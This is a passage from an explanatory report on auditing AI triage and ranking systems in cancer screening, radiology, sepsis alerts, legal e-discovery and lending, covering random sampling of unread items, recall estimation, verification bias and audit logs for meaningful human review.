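The gain of one cancer per 1,000 women is the number of extra cancers that radiologists found with the AI's help, minus any low-scored cancers that only the ordinary readers found. Leaving scans unread can't have produced the extra detections, so a hospital could keep most of the benefit by using the AI on the high-scored scans and having one person read the others, much as the Swedish trial did. The gain appeared only in standard mammograms. Detection stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional version, so the argument for leaving those scans unread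 depends on the time it saves.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a retrospective Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis scans. If radiologists had read only the high-risk scans, they would have done about 70% less reading and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening found. In a programme that finds six cancers per 1,000 women, that would be about 16 missed cancers for every 100,000 women screened. A much lower cut-off would still miss some cancers. In *Artificial Intelligence Evaluation of 122 969 Mammography Examinations*, also from Norway, five of the 752 cancers found at screening had the lowest possible score.

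These estimates count only the cancers that radiologists found, and software can get better at detecting those without getting better at detecting the ones that radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. Software can't detect a cancer that wasn't yet visible, but Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

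The literature on software that clears normal films by itself is larger for chest X-rays. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies and put the software's overall sensitivity at 97.8%, but results varied widely between studies.

| Where the films came from | Films | Share cleared by software | Abnormal films cleared by mistake | Share of all abnormal films |
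|---|---|---|---|---|
| General population, Moscow | 575,549 | 54.8% | 290 | 0.1% |
| Visa screening centres, UAE | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 749 | 3.8% |
| Hospitals, Netherlands | 1,670 | 53.0% | 18 | 8.0% |
| General population, India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 1,011 | 33.3% |

In the Indian study, only about one in 1,000 of the cleared films was abnormal, but the software had cleared a third of all the abnormal films. The example of 100,000 items has the same gap between the elusion rate and recall.

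The Moscow result, from Vasilev's own team, looks the best but may be the least informative. The software didn't clear 260,058 films, and the review counts all of them as truly abnormal. That would make 45% of the films abnormal, but the review puts the usual share at 1% to 20%. If the true share in Moscow was in that range, the 290 films the software missed would be 0.25% to 5% of the abnormal ones.

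Hospitals can set the software to miss fewer abnormal films, but it then clears fewer normal ones. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, cite studies with sensitivity above 99% in which the software correctly cleared only 28% to 67% of normal films. They also point out that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan after a normal film, and software that processes only the image can't take that history or those symptoms into account.

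UK law currently requires a human operator to sign the final report, so hospitals cannot use such software without a reader. In the EU, the company Oxipit is certified to sell a product that reports normal chest X-rays by itself. Nash and colleagues warn that when radiologists stop reading these films, hospitals can no longer run their usual audits for discrepancies in radiologists' reports. They suggest that radiologists read a random selection of the cleared films instead.

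### Moving one patient up the list

Much of the triage software in US hospitals is supposed to change only the order in which radiologists read scans. The software analyses scans and notifies clinicians when one looks urgent. The Food and Drug Administration has a separate category for it under 21 CFR 892.2080. Under that regulation, the software "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and the usual standard of care remains the default for every case.

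This rule keeps every patient on the list, but a patient's place on it can change. Suppose 40 head scans are waiting for one radiologist, who spends six minutes on each. Five of the patients have bleeding in the brain, and their scans are 4th, 12th, 20th, 28th and 36th in order of arrival. The software flags eight scans, including four of the five bleeds, but misses the one that arrived 4th.

The table shows how long these patients wait for a finished report. In the middle column, the radiologist reads the eight flagged scans first and then reads the rest in order of arrival. In the last column, the software ranks all 40 scans and puts the missed patient at the bottom.

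| | Order of arrival | Flagged scans first | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four bleeds the software caught (average) | 144 minutes | 27 minutes | 27 minutes |
| The bleed it missed | 24 minutes | 72 minutes | 240 minutes |
| All five bleeds (average) | 120 minutes | 36 minutes | 70 minutes |
| All 40 patients (average) | 123 minutes | 123 minutes | 123 minutes |

The last row doesn't change because the radiologist works at the same speed throughout, so the time some patients gain equals the time others lose. This is usually worthwhile, since most of the patients who wait longer aren't in danger. But the missed patient waits three times as long when flagged scans go first, and ten times as long under the full ranking. Her wait could be even longer on a real list, because newly flagged scans would keep arriving and going ahead of hers. A hospital that tracked only the average wait for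 patients with bleeds would see a large improvement under either system.

Triage software can grade abnormal scans as normal. In a Singapore hospital study included in Vasilev and colleagues' review, a system did this with 299 of 12,711 abnormal chest films. Many of those patients may not have needed urgent care, but each would have gone to the back of a list sorted by grade.

A hospital can limit the damage by setting a maximum wait. If the radiologist in the example followed the full ranking for 90 minutes and then went back to the order of arrival, the missed patient would have a report within 114 minutes. The four bleeds that the software caught would still come first.

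### A sepsis alert that missed most cases

Hospitals also use scores to direct attention to patients on the wards, and one widely used system did this badly. Epic, a US company that sells electronic health record software, supplied hospitals with a model that predicted which patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital from 2018 and 2019 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

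Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model would have flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, including 843 of the sepsis cases. It would have missed the other 1,709, about two-thirds. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model also added little to what doctors already knew, because only 183 of the sepsis patients it flagged had not received antibiotics in time.

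The researchers could count the 1,709 sepsis cases the alert missed because doctors and nurses kept caring for patients who triggered no alert, and the hospital's records showed who became ill. If staff had checked for sepsis only when the alert fired, many more of those cases would have gone untreated for longer, and some might never have been recorded as sepsis.

The health news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had changed the model to use a more standard definition of when sepsis begins, and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Local training should help where patients or record-keeping differ from those in Epic's original training data. It also makes a good result at one hospital weaker evidence about the version running at another, so each hospital has to test its own.

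### How medicine finds out what it missed

A cancer that screening misses will often cause symptoms later. A doctor then diagnoses it and a registry records it, whatever score the scan had and whether or not anyone read it. The Swedish researchers matched the women in their trial to a regional cancer registry. A bank has no comparable record for the people it turns away. An agency that ignores a tip will probably learn of its mistake if an attack follows. If no attack follows, it can't tell whether the tip was harmless or the plan fell through.

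Even in medicine, the number of misses researchers count depends on how long they wait. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* followed up 115,973 NHS mammograms for 39 months. Of the cancers found by then, the first radiologist to read each scan had caught 43.7%, and Google's AI would have caught 54.1%. Two readers in the Swedish trial caught 73.8%, but the researchers counted later cancers over a shorter period. Some cancers that appear three years after a scan weren't present when it was taken, so a longer follow-up reveals more real misses but also includes more cancers that nobody could have caught.

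Medicine can also assign attention at random, to separate the effect of the software from differences between patients or readers. In the Swedish trial, radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans they would read. Another Swedish randomised trial, ScreenTrustMRI, tested whether women with high scores should get extra attention even after radiologists had cleared them. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the trial compared MRI with no MRI in 1,315 such women. It counted cancers that appeared between screenings, had already grown large or had spread to the lymph nodes. Over 27 months, these occurred in 4.8 per 1,000 women who had an MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 who didn't. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly three women against 17, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The design carries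 little risk for women with low scores, who get the same care as before.

The UK has begun recruiting for EDITH, a much larger trial that will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

Trials this large are slow. The Swedish trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026, when a newer version of the software already existed. Results also may not transfer to new sites. When the NHS study ran Google's system on live cases at 12 sites, the data differed enough from the earlier mammograms that the researchers had to reset the threshold.

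Lång and colleagues stored the trial's mammograms so that they can run later versions of the software on the same scans and compare the scores with what happened to the women. Other organisations could do part of this even without a registry. If they keep the items that nobody read, as far as privacy law allows, they can later rescore them with a better model or have people read some of them.

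## Whether random samples can measure what nobody was shown

Keeping unread items helps only if somebody later reads some of them. Lawyers in large US lawsuits do this routinely, and they probably have more experience than anyone else estimating what a ranking has hidden.

### How lawyers check the documents they did not read

In a US civil lawsuit, each side must search its files and hand over the documents the other side requests, a process called discovery. A large company may have millions of emails to search. In technology-assisted review, software learns from lawyers' decisions and ranks the documents, and lawyers read from the top until few relevant ones turn up. *An Uncommon Task* (Delgado, Barocas and Levy, 2022) describes how lawyers and computer scientists tested such methods together in mock lawsuits from 2006 to 2011. One was first used in a court case in 2012. Courts in the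 US, Ireland, the UK and Australia have since approved the practice, according to Grossman and Cormack.

People are bad at judging when they have found enough. Cormack and Grossman, in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, cite a study of searchers who stopped when they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents but had found only 20%. Reading everything is also an imperfect standard. In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) estimated that two teams using software did better than professional reviewers would have done by reading the whole collection.

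The simplest check is an elusion test. Lawyers read a random sample of the unread documents and multiply the share that are relevant by the total number of unread documents.

Some courts order a more thorough version. In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois told the parties to divide their documents into three piles: those that reviewers had judged relevant, those that reviewers had read and rejected, and those that the software had kept from them. Each party that used such software would draw 500 documents at random from the first pile, 500 from the second and 2,000 from the third, then mix them together. A lawyer who knew the case would judge all 3,000 without being told which pile a document came from or what anyone had decided about it. Multiplying the relevant share of each sample by the size of its pile gives three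 estimates, and

recall ≈ found ÷ (found + wrongly rejected + never read).

The order describes a recall estimate of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but the estimate alone isn't enough to show that a review was adequate. The other side also receives a table of the judgements and a copy of every relevant document the review missed, except privileged ones. If the missed documents are numerous and add something new, the review continues and the parties may have to repeat the test.

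The lawyer judges the sample blind because someone who knows that a document came from the reject pile expects to reject it. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) compares reviewers who know the earlier decisions to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people who knew the answer. Mixing the piles probably also reduces the tendency to miss rare items, because it puts up to 500 relevant documents among the 3,000.

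A recent test shows why the documents that reviewers reject need their own sample. The law firm Redgrave used 45,004 documents from the opioid industry. Reviewers first read the 34,409 that a ranking tool picked out, in the order it chose, and later read the other 10,595. An expert separately judged a random 1,000 of the whole collection and found 73 relevant. The figures in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, by Cormack and Grossman (2026), imply that the tool picked out 71 of those 73, and that reviewers accepted only 47 of the 71. The tool did so well partly because it picked out three-quarters of the collection. An elusion test would have covered the two relevant documents that the tool left out, but none of the 24 that reviewers rejected.

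Lawyers can also sample during the review. By default, Relativity's queue gives reviewers one random document in every ten. It does this to train the model, but the same documents could provide a running count of what the ranking is missing. Relativity recommends including them early in a project. Removing them later would end the count just as the team was deciding whether it had read enough.

Courts disagree about who may see the results. One court declined to make LinkedIn disclose its elusion estimates, partly because the company had already disclosed what the parties' protocol required, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026). In July 2026, another court in the same district ordered a company to hand over a random sample of the training documents its reviewers had marked not relevant, after the Federal Trade Commission objected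 to the scope of the company's production (Paul Hastings, *When the AI Is the Reviewer*).

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) gives three reasons why lawyers can measure this work. The documents are a fixed set, a person can establish the right answer for a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is a rate. Lawyers also have an advantage because relevant documents are often fairly common. They made up 7.3% of the expert's sample in the Redgrave test, compared with 0.2% of the items in the running example.

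### Why the sample has to come from below the cut-off

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that an agency can't judge how much its ranking missed by using only the items its reviewers have read. Suppose two agencies have identical records for the 1,000 items they showed reviewers. At one, none of the 99,000 unshown items matters, and at the other they all do. Any calculation that uses only the shown items gives both agencies the same answer, so any upper limit on misses that holds for both must be at least 99,000.

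If the share of important items falls steadily as the reviewers work down the list, the agency could estimate the share below the cut-off by assuming the trend continues. But that relies on the scores being roughly right, and the items that matter most here are those the model scored far too low.

### What a thousand unshown items can show

Suppose the agency reads a random 1,000 of the 99,000 unshown items. If 50 of the unshown items are important, the chance that the sample includes none of them is about 60%. In general, this chance is about (1 − n/N)^M, where N is the number of unshown items, n is the sample size and M is the number of important unshown items.

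The agency doesn't know that there are 50, so it has to infer an upper limit on M from what it finds. If it finds nothing, that limit is about 295, because with a larger M it would find nothing less than 5% of the time. The table gives the limit for other results and the lowest recall each allows, assuming that reviewers find all 150 important items they were shown.

| Important items in the sample | Chance of this result | Best estimate of misses | Misses still possible at 95% confidence | Lowest recall |
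|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0 | 295 | 34% |
| 1 | 31% | 99 | 465 | 24% |
| 2 | 8% | 198 | 620 | 19% |

The true recall is 75%. None of these results gives an estimate close to 50 misses, because each missed item found in the sample counts as 99. Finding nothing in the 1,000 rejected items checked is both the most likely result and the most misleading, because a manager who hears it will probably conclude that the ranking is safe.

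A larger sample narrows the range. The margin of error on the estimated number of misses is about

1.96 × √(M × (N/n − 1)).

To estimate the 50 misses to within 25, the agency would have to read about 23,000 items. At the pace implied by Patel's figures, that would take one analyst 21 to 33 days.

An auditor who chooses what to read more cleverly must still do much of this work. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the number of unshown items an audit must read to rule out M or more misses grows in proportion to N/M, even if the auditor picks each item in light of the earlier ones. To rule out 50 or more misses with 95% confidence, an audit that always passes a ranking with no misses must read at least about 1,900 unshown items on average. A plain random sample of about 5,800 is enough, provided that none of the sampled items matters.

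Sampling works much better when relevant items are common. In the paper's worked example, a tool selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences for review. Auditors read 300 of the rejected sentences and find nothing relevant, so the tool missed at most 853. They also read 500 of the selected sentences and find 100 relevant, so the tool found at least 4,983. Recall is therefore at least 85%, and the auditors have read only 800 sentences. Missing 853 sentences is tolerable when the tool finds about 5,000, but 853 is more than four times the total number of items the agency in the running example was looking for.

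For the same reason, standards written for lawsuits may not suit an agency that looks for rare threats. Suppose the agency followed the Illinois order. Its reviewers catch 80% of the important items they see, so its true recall is 60%. Even if the agency knew exactly how many important items its reviewers caught and missed, its recall estimate would depend on how many turned up in the 2,000 items sampled from the unshown pile. The agency would find none 36% of the time and report recall of 80%, the top of the court's range. It would find one 37% of the time and report 60%. The rest of the time, it would find two or more and report 48% or less.

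Another court tried to set the precision instead of the sample size. In an antitrust case brought by peanut farmers, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Validation Protocol Order* (2020) required a sample large enough to estimate recall to within three percentage points, but capped the main part of the sample at 2,500 documents. Assuming its reviewers made no errors, the agency would need to read about 74,000 of its 99,000 unshown items to reach that precision. The cap would therefore apply, and the margin would be far wider.

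A cap on the elusion rate can be even weaker. In *James v. Cerebras*, the parties agreed to a maximum of 3%, tested at 95% confidence, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol* (2026). On 99,000 items, 3% allows 2,970 misses. The agency's pile contains only 200 items that matter, so a ranking that missed all of them would pass.

### When the people who read the sample make mistakes

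The arithmetic so far assumes that whoever reads the sample makes no mistakes. Suppose they wrongly flag only 0.5% of harmless items. In a sample of 1,000, they will flag about five harmless items and, on average, half a real miss. If the agency counts every flag as a real miss, it will estimate more than 500 misses when there are 50.

There is a standard correction. If readers catch a share s of the items that matter and wrongly flag a share f of those that don't, then

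true share = (flagged share − f) ÷ (s − f).

If s is 80% and f is 0.5%, readers would flag about 0.54% of the sample on average, and the formula would give the correct 50 misses. But the estimate depends heavily on f. If the agency believed its readers wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless items, it would estimate about 174 misses, and at 0.6% the estimate would be negative. To measure f to within 0.05 percentage points, the agency would have to test its readers on about 76,000 harmless items.

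Having someone check every flagged item takes much less work. The sample produces only five or six flags, so an expert can study each one, preferably mixed with unflagged items so that the expert can't tell which were flagged. This check removes most of the false finds but can't recover important items that the first reader overlooked. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari allow for overlooked items by dividing the upper limit on misses by the lowest share of important items that readers can be relied on to catch. If that share is 80% and no important items are found in the sample, the upper limit rises from 295 misses to about 369, and recall could be as low as 29%.

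Real readers can have error rates much higher than 0.5%. In *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, Grossman and Cormack (2012) examined a 2009 exercise in which teams could appeal first-pass reviewers' decisions to a senior lawyer. The lawyers reversed 28.8% of the decisions that a document was relevant and 2.6% of the decisions that it wasn't. The paper's counts imply that first-pass reviewers wrongly flagged about 3.7% of the irrelevant documents and missed about 22% of the relevant ones. With a 3.7% false-positive rate, a sample of 1,000 from the running example would contain about 37 false finds. The documents in the exercise were probably harder to judge than a random selection from the bottom of a ranking, but only appealed decisions could be reversed, so some errors would have gone uncounted.

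Grossman and Cormack re-read a sample of the reversed decisions and judged that in more than 90% of them one side was clearly wrong, which suggests that few of the reversals came from differences of opinion about relevance. Experts are not perfectly consistent either. A senior archivist in Virginia re-read some of a former governor's emails more than two years after first classifying them, without seeing his earlier decisions. Of the emails he put in a category at least once, he put 60% to 81% there both times, depending on the category. Before an agency can measure how many threats its ranking missed, it needs a written definition of a threat that two people can apply in the same way.

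### Reading more where misses are likely

An agency can get the same precision from less reading if it samples more heavily near the cut-off, where most of a roughly accurate model's misses should be. Suppose 40 of the 50 missed items are among the 9,000 ranked just below the cut-off and the other ten are spread among the remaining 90,000. The agency could read a random 4,500 of the first group and 6,800 of the second. Those 11,300 items would let it estimate the number of misses about as precisely as 23,000 chosen at random from all 99,000.

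It then has to weight what it finds. If πᵢ is the chance that item i had of being selected, the estimate is

misses ≈ the sum of 1/πᵢ over the important items found.

An item near the cut-off had a one in two chance of selection, so each important item found there counts as two. One found further down counts as about 13. If readers find 20 important items near the cut-off and one further down, the estimated total is 53. An agency that forgot the weights and scaled up all 21 finds equally would report 184.

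Every item must have some chance of selection. If the agency sampled only the 9,000 items near the cut-off, it would estimate 40 misses at best and learn nothing about the other 90,000. That would be dangerous if the model handles a language badly, because it might rank threats in that language at the very bottom. Even after reading 6,800 items from the lower group and finding nothing, the agency couldn't rule out about 38 misses there. Heavier sampling near the cut-off saves work if the ranking is roughly right, but it protects less against the errors that would surprise people most.

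Agencies that receive a new pile every day can also combine small samples. For rare items, the margin of error as a share of the estimate is about 1.96 ÷ √k, where k is the number of important items found. With 15 found, the margin is about half the estimate. Reducing it to a quarter requires about 61, and reducing it to a tenth requires nearly 400.

If the running example describes a typical day, reading 100 unshown items a day would turn up one important item about every 20 days, and 15 in about 300 days. That means reading about 30,000 items, more than the 23,000 needed for a single day's pile, because the pile keeps growing and the sample never covers much of it. The reading would take one analyst about an hour a day. If the agency can't spare the hour, it could skip the 100 lowest-ranked items that reviewers normally see. Under the earlier assumptions, those contain about two important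 items, so the agency would miss about two a day to find one every 20 days. That would be worthwhile only if the agency used what it learned from the sample to improve the ranking, move the cut-off or justify hiring more people.

Combined samples describe a single system only if that system stays the same. If a supplier updates the model in month six, the earlier results describe software the agency no longer uses. The incoming material can also change, for instance if people who send threats switch to images.

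The agency also must choose the ranking and the sampling rule before it looks at the results. Suppose it finds two misses, retrains the model to catch them and reports that the new model misses nothing in the sample. That report doesn't show that the model has improved on other items, because the agency built the new model to fit those in the sample. The agency can use the misses to improve the model, but it needs a fresh sample to measure the improvement. For similar reasons, a manager shouldn't be free to stop sampling on the first day the figures look good.

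### When nobody records the outcome

A lawyer can find out whether an unread document is relevant by reading it. In lending and much of medicine, a person who examines a case can only make another prediction. The true answer exists only if somebody later grants the loan or does the test, so a bank can't tell from a rejected application whether the applicant would have repaid.

Ordinary records can make a filter look much better than it is. Suppose a clinic gives 10,000 people a quick test for a disease that 100 of them have. The test is positive for 80 of the ill and 500 of the healthy. Doctors send all 580 for a definitive scan, along with 5% of the 9,420 people who tested negative. The negative group contains 20 ill people, and the scans find one of them. The clinic's records now show 81 confirmed cases, including 80 that the quick test caught, so the test seems to catch 99% of cases when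 it actually catches 80%.

Statisticians call this verification bias. If the clinic chose the 5% at random, weighting corrects it. The ill person among them had a one in 20 chance of a scan, so counts as 20, which gives 80 out of 100. If doctors chose people who looked unwell, the weight is wrong because ill people were more likely to be selected. The clinic could still correct the figure if it had recorded what the doctors saw and how that affected their choice, but few routine records are that detailed. The Swedish screening researchers avoided much of this problem by using the cancer registry.

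The agency in the running example would make a stronger version of the clinic's mistake if it judged its ranking by confirmed threats. All 120 threats that its reviewers confirmed came from above the cut-off, so its files would contain no threats that the ranking had missed.

Lenders can guess how rejected applicants would have behaved by extending the pattern among accepted borrowers to lower scores, or by looking at how rejected applicants repaid loans from other lenders. The first method assumes that the pattern continues below the cut-off. The second leaves out applicants whom every lender refused, and those who got a loan elsewhere may have had strengths that the score didn't capture.

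### Lending to some people below the cut-off

A bank can measure its missed borrowers more directly by approving some applicants below the cut-off at random. In the OCC's teaching example, 1,000 people score below the cut-off, and 114 of them would fall behind on a loan. If the bank approves 200 of the 1,000 by lottery, about 23 will fall behind, roughly 11 more than among 200 typical borrowers above the cut-off. The bank would then estimate that about 11% of the whole group would fall behind, give or take four percentage points. From this it could learn that an assumed rate of 20% was far too high, but it couldn't be sure that 15% was.

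If each borrower who falls behind costs the bank as much as ten good borrowers earn it, the 200 loans would together lose about as much as 50 good loans earn. The bank can reduce this loss by weighting the lottery so that, for example, people just below the cut-off have a one in three chance of getting a loan and people at the bottom have a one in 50 chance. It then weights the outcomes in the same way as an agency weights its finds.

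The ethical case for the lottery is that everyone who would have got a loan under a strict cut-off still gets one, and applicants who lose the draw are no worse off. Those who win get credit they would otherwise have been denied, and most of them repay it. If the bank lowers its cut-off because of the results, later applicants benefit too.

The main objection is that the 23 who fall behind may face charges and a damaged credit record because the bank wanted information. It lent to them knowing that their risk was about twice the usual, and they probably didn't know they were in an experiment. Two applicants with identical files also get different answers for a reason neither could have influenced, which is hard to explain to the one who was refused.

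A bank can meet much of this objection by keeping the loans small, excluding anyone who clearly can't afford the payments, telling applicants about the scheme, and bearing the losses itself instead of pursuing people who fall behind. The unequal treatment is harder to remove. But a fixed cut-off also treats two nearly identical people differently if one scores 199 and the other 200, and a lottery at least gives the person with 199 a chance.

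The argument doesn't extend to every field. A hospital that biopsied random healthy people would injure some of them, and a court that released random defendants it considered dangerous would put other people at risk. Reading a random tip takes a few minutes and harms nobody physically, although it intrudes on someone's privacy.

### When the model learns only from shown cases

Leaving cases out of a model's training data at random mainly makes the model less precise, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari note, but leaving them out by score can bias it. Suppose 40 of the 200 important items in the running example are in a dialect that the model handles badly. It scores ten of them above the cut-off and 30 below. Reviewers catch eight of the ten and wrongly dismiss the other two.

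Many systems treat a case that nobody pursued as harmless. If this one does, it will retrain on 40 threats in the dialect, eight labelled as threats and 32 as harmless. It will probably rank such messages even lower next time, so reviewers will see and confirm fewer of them. The share of shown items that matter may well rise, because the model is concentrating on the kinds of threat it already recognises, and staff would see that rise as an improvement.

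Leaving unread items out of the training data is better, since the 30 would no longer count as harmless. But the model would then have just ten threats in the dialect to learn from, two of them mislabelled. Adding a random sample of 1,000 unshown items would help little, because it would include any of the 30 only about a quarter of the time. The agency would do better to search for messages in the dialect, or for items the model is unsure about, and have people label those.

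If the material people are looking for is common enough, a modest sample can train a good model without relying on a biased history. Using the Redgrave documents, Cormack and Grossman trained an older machine-learning method on a weighted sample of 2,000 that first-pass reviewers had labelled. The model could reach more than 90% recall, and its decisions agreed with the expert's slightly more often than those reviewers' decisions did. The agency in the running example couldn't expect the same, because a plain random sample of 2,000 would be expected to contain only four important items.

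### The person wrongly ranked low

Someone whose application or tip was wrongly ranked low could object that random sampling doesn't help them. If an agency reads 1,000 of the 99,000 unshown items, each has about a 1% chance of being read. On average, the agency reads one of the 50 wrongly ranked items for every two samples it draws, and the others remain unread.

The objection is right that a sample doesn't help an individual whose case wasn't checked, which is why the ICO doesn't count spot-checks as human involvement in the decisions nobody checked. In a lawsuit, knowing what share of the relevant documents the search found can be enough, because the other side is entitled to a reasonable search, not to every document. But knowing that the software finds 75% of good candidates doesn't help a job applicant it has misjudged.

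Samples can do more for groups. Suppose 5,000 of the unshown items are in a minority language and contain 20 of the 50 misses. A random 1,000 from the whole pile would include about 50 items in that language and would have only an 18% chance of catching any of the 20. If the agency drew all 1,000 from the minority-language items, it would have about a 99% chance of catching at least one. So a sample can protect people who share a problem if somebody suspects the problem and looks for it. The agency can then send every item in that language to a person until it has fixed the model.

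Individuals also need a way to challenge decisions, such as notice of the decision and a right to human review. Complaints can't replace sampling, because they come only from people who know something went wrong and have the time and confidence to say so. But the two are useful together. If a random sample suggests that 5% of a lender's refusals were mistakes and reviewers uphold only 0.1% of complaints, the lender should check whether its complaint reviewers are just confirming the score.

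Notice and appeal do not help the intended victim of an attack if the tip warning of it was ranked below the cut-off. A random sample may be the only reason anyone ever reads such a tip.

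## What logs and planted test cases can prove about a review

A random sample can reveal what reviewers didn't see because of a ranking, but an organisation must also be able to show that its reviewers properly assessed the cases they did see. Uber couldn't show this in an Amsterdam lawsuit and lost most of the case as a result.

Four drivers sued after Uber deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged possible fraud. It said a specialist team then investigated, and two of its members had to agree before an account was deactivated. The district court accepted this in 2021. According to De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, the judges relied on Uber's explanation when they found that there had been "meaningful human intervention".

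In April 2023 the court of appeal wanted evidence of human involvement as well as an explanation. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the court held the decisions about three of the drivers to be solely automated, because Uber had not shown how people influenced them and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before deactivating him, and the court thought this made real human involvement plausible. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for temporarily blocked drivers whom the team had spoken to before deciding whether to make the block permanent. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, says the court saw the reviews as "only a symbolic act".

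In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over a different failure. CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the decisions involved a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber disputes part of this, but reports of its position differ. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports the company as saying that it never automated permanent deactivations, while Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports it as saying that it no longer does so. Uber has appealed, and the EDPB notes that there is no final court decision yet.

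Uber also says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. A reliable record of who at Uber opened each of those accounts, and when, would probably let the two sides settle that part of the dispute quickly.

Public bodies have the same difficulty. The Dutch regulator told the Belastingdienst, the country's tax authority, that people were not always meaningfully involved after software had selected a taxpayer, or that the authority could not yet prove that they were.

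### A log that could support an audit

An auditor needs some facts about every case, and more about the cases that reviewers opened.

| Record | For which cases | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score | All | How did the machine rate this case, and was it right? |
| Position | All | How many cases were ahead of it? |
| Model version | All | Which system produced the score, and can results from different months go together? |
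| Cut-off | All | Would a lower threshold or more staff have brought it to a reviewer? |
| Displayed or not | All | Did anyone have a chance to correct the score? |
| Time open | Shown | Could the reviewer have read it? |
| Evidence opened | Shown | Did the reviewer look beyond the score or summary? |
| View before the score | Shown | What would the reviewer have decided alone? |
| View after the score | Shown | Did the score change the reviewer's mind? |
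| Decision | Shown | Did the reviewer depart from the recommendation? |
| Reason | Shown | Did the reviewer use facts about this case? |
| Later outcome | Shown, and others where known | Was the decision right? |

Organisations seem most likely to leave out records of the cases reviewers were never shown, because no reviewer acted on those cases. Without these records, nobody can draw the random samples that measure what the ranking missed, or tell a rejected applicant that she ranked 91st in a week when the recruiter stopped at 60. Where the cut-off depends on when reviewers run out of time, the software should record the last position they reached. Search logs like those intelligence agencies keep don't fill this gap, because they cover only what an analyst looked for.

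The extra records take up little space. At 100 bytes per item, a day's log of 100,000 items would fill about ten megabytes. The log can link to the original messages or applications instead of copying them, which also limits the spread of personal data.

Reviewers' first views are harder to collect, because the software has to hide the score and the rank until the reviewer has answered. But final decisions alone can't show whether a reviewer changed their mind after seeing the AI's output. In the experiment on tumour samples, the researchers needed the experts' first answers, given without the AI, to count how often experts gave up a correct answer. An organisation could collect first views on a random tenth of its cases if collecting them for every case takes too long.

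A written reason is useful if it contains something the machine didn't supply. "Low affordability score" only repeats the output, whereas "Income fell in March because of parental leave, and she is now back at work" could come only from someone who had read the file. Reviewers can still paste the same sentence into hundreds of cases, so an auditor should search for duplicates.

### Why override rates mislead

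Many organisations measure oversight by how often reviewers override the machine. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the consultation draft of a guide by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), calls this a simple method that can be a starting point for further investigation.

Suppose the machine is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and reviewers override it in 20. The override rate is 2% whether all 20 overrides correct errors or all 20 introduce them.

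| | All 20 overrides right | Two right | 20 chosen at random | No review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine errors caught | 20 (40%) | 2 (4%) | 1 (2%) | 0 |
| New errors added | 0 | 18 | 19 | 0 |
| Errors left at the end | 30 | 66 | 68 | 50 |

If only two of the overrides were right, the organisation would make fewer mistakes without the reviewers. Similarly, the recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment gained nothing from their many overrides.

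If the machine is wrong in a share e of cases, and reviewers correct a share c of its errors and wrongly reverse a share w of its correct results, then

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × w.

A manager can't interpret the override rate on its own, because a low rate can result from a good machine or inattentive staff. The rate is more useful when it changes. If overrides fall from 6% to 1% in the month that a daily quota begins, and the model version and mix of cases stay the same, the quota is the likely cause.

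A manager who has measured c and w in some other way can work backwards to the machine's error rate:

e = (override rate − w) ÷ (c − w).

For example, if reviewers catch 80% of errors, wrongly reverse 1% of correct results and override 3% of all cases, the machine is wrong in about 2.5% of cases. Out of 1,000 cases, that is about 25 errors. The reviewers fix 20 of them and introduce about ten new ones, leaving about 15.

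### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The time a reviewer spends on a case can prove that they didn't read it, though it can't prove that they did.

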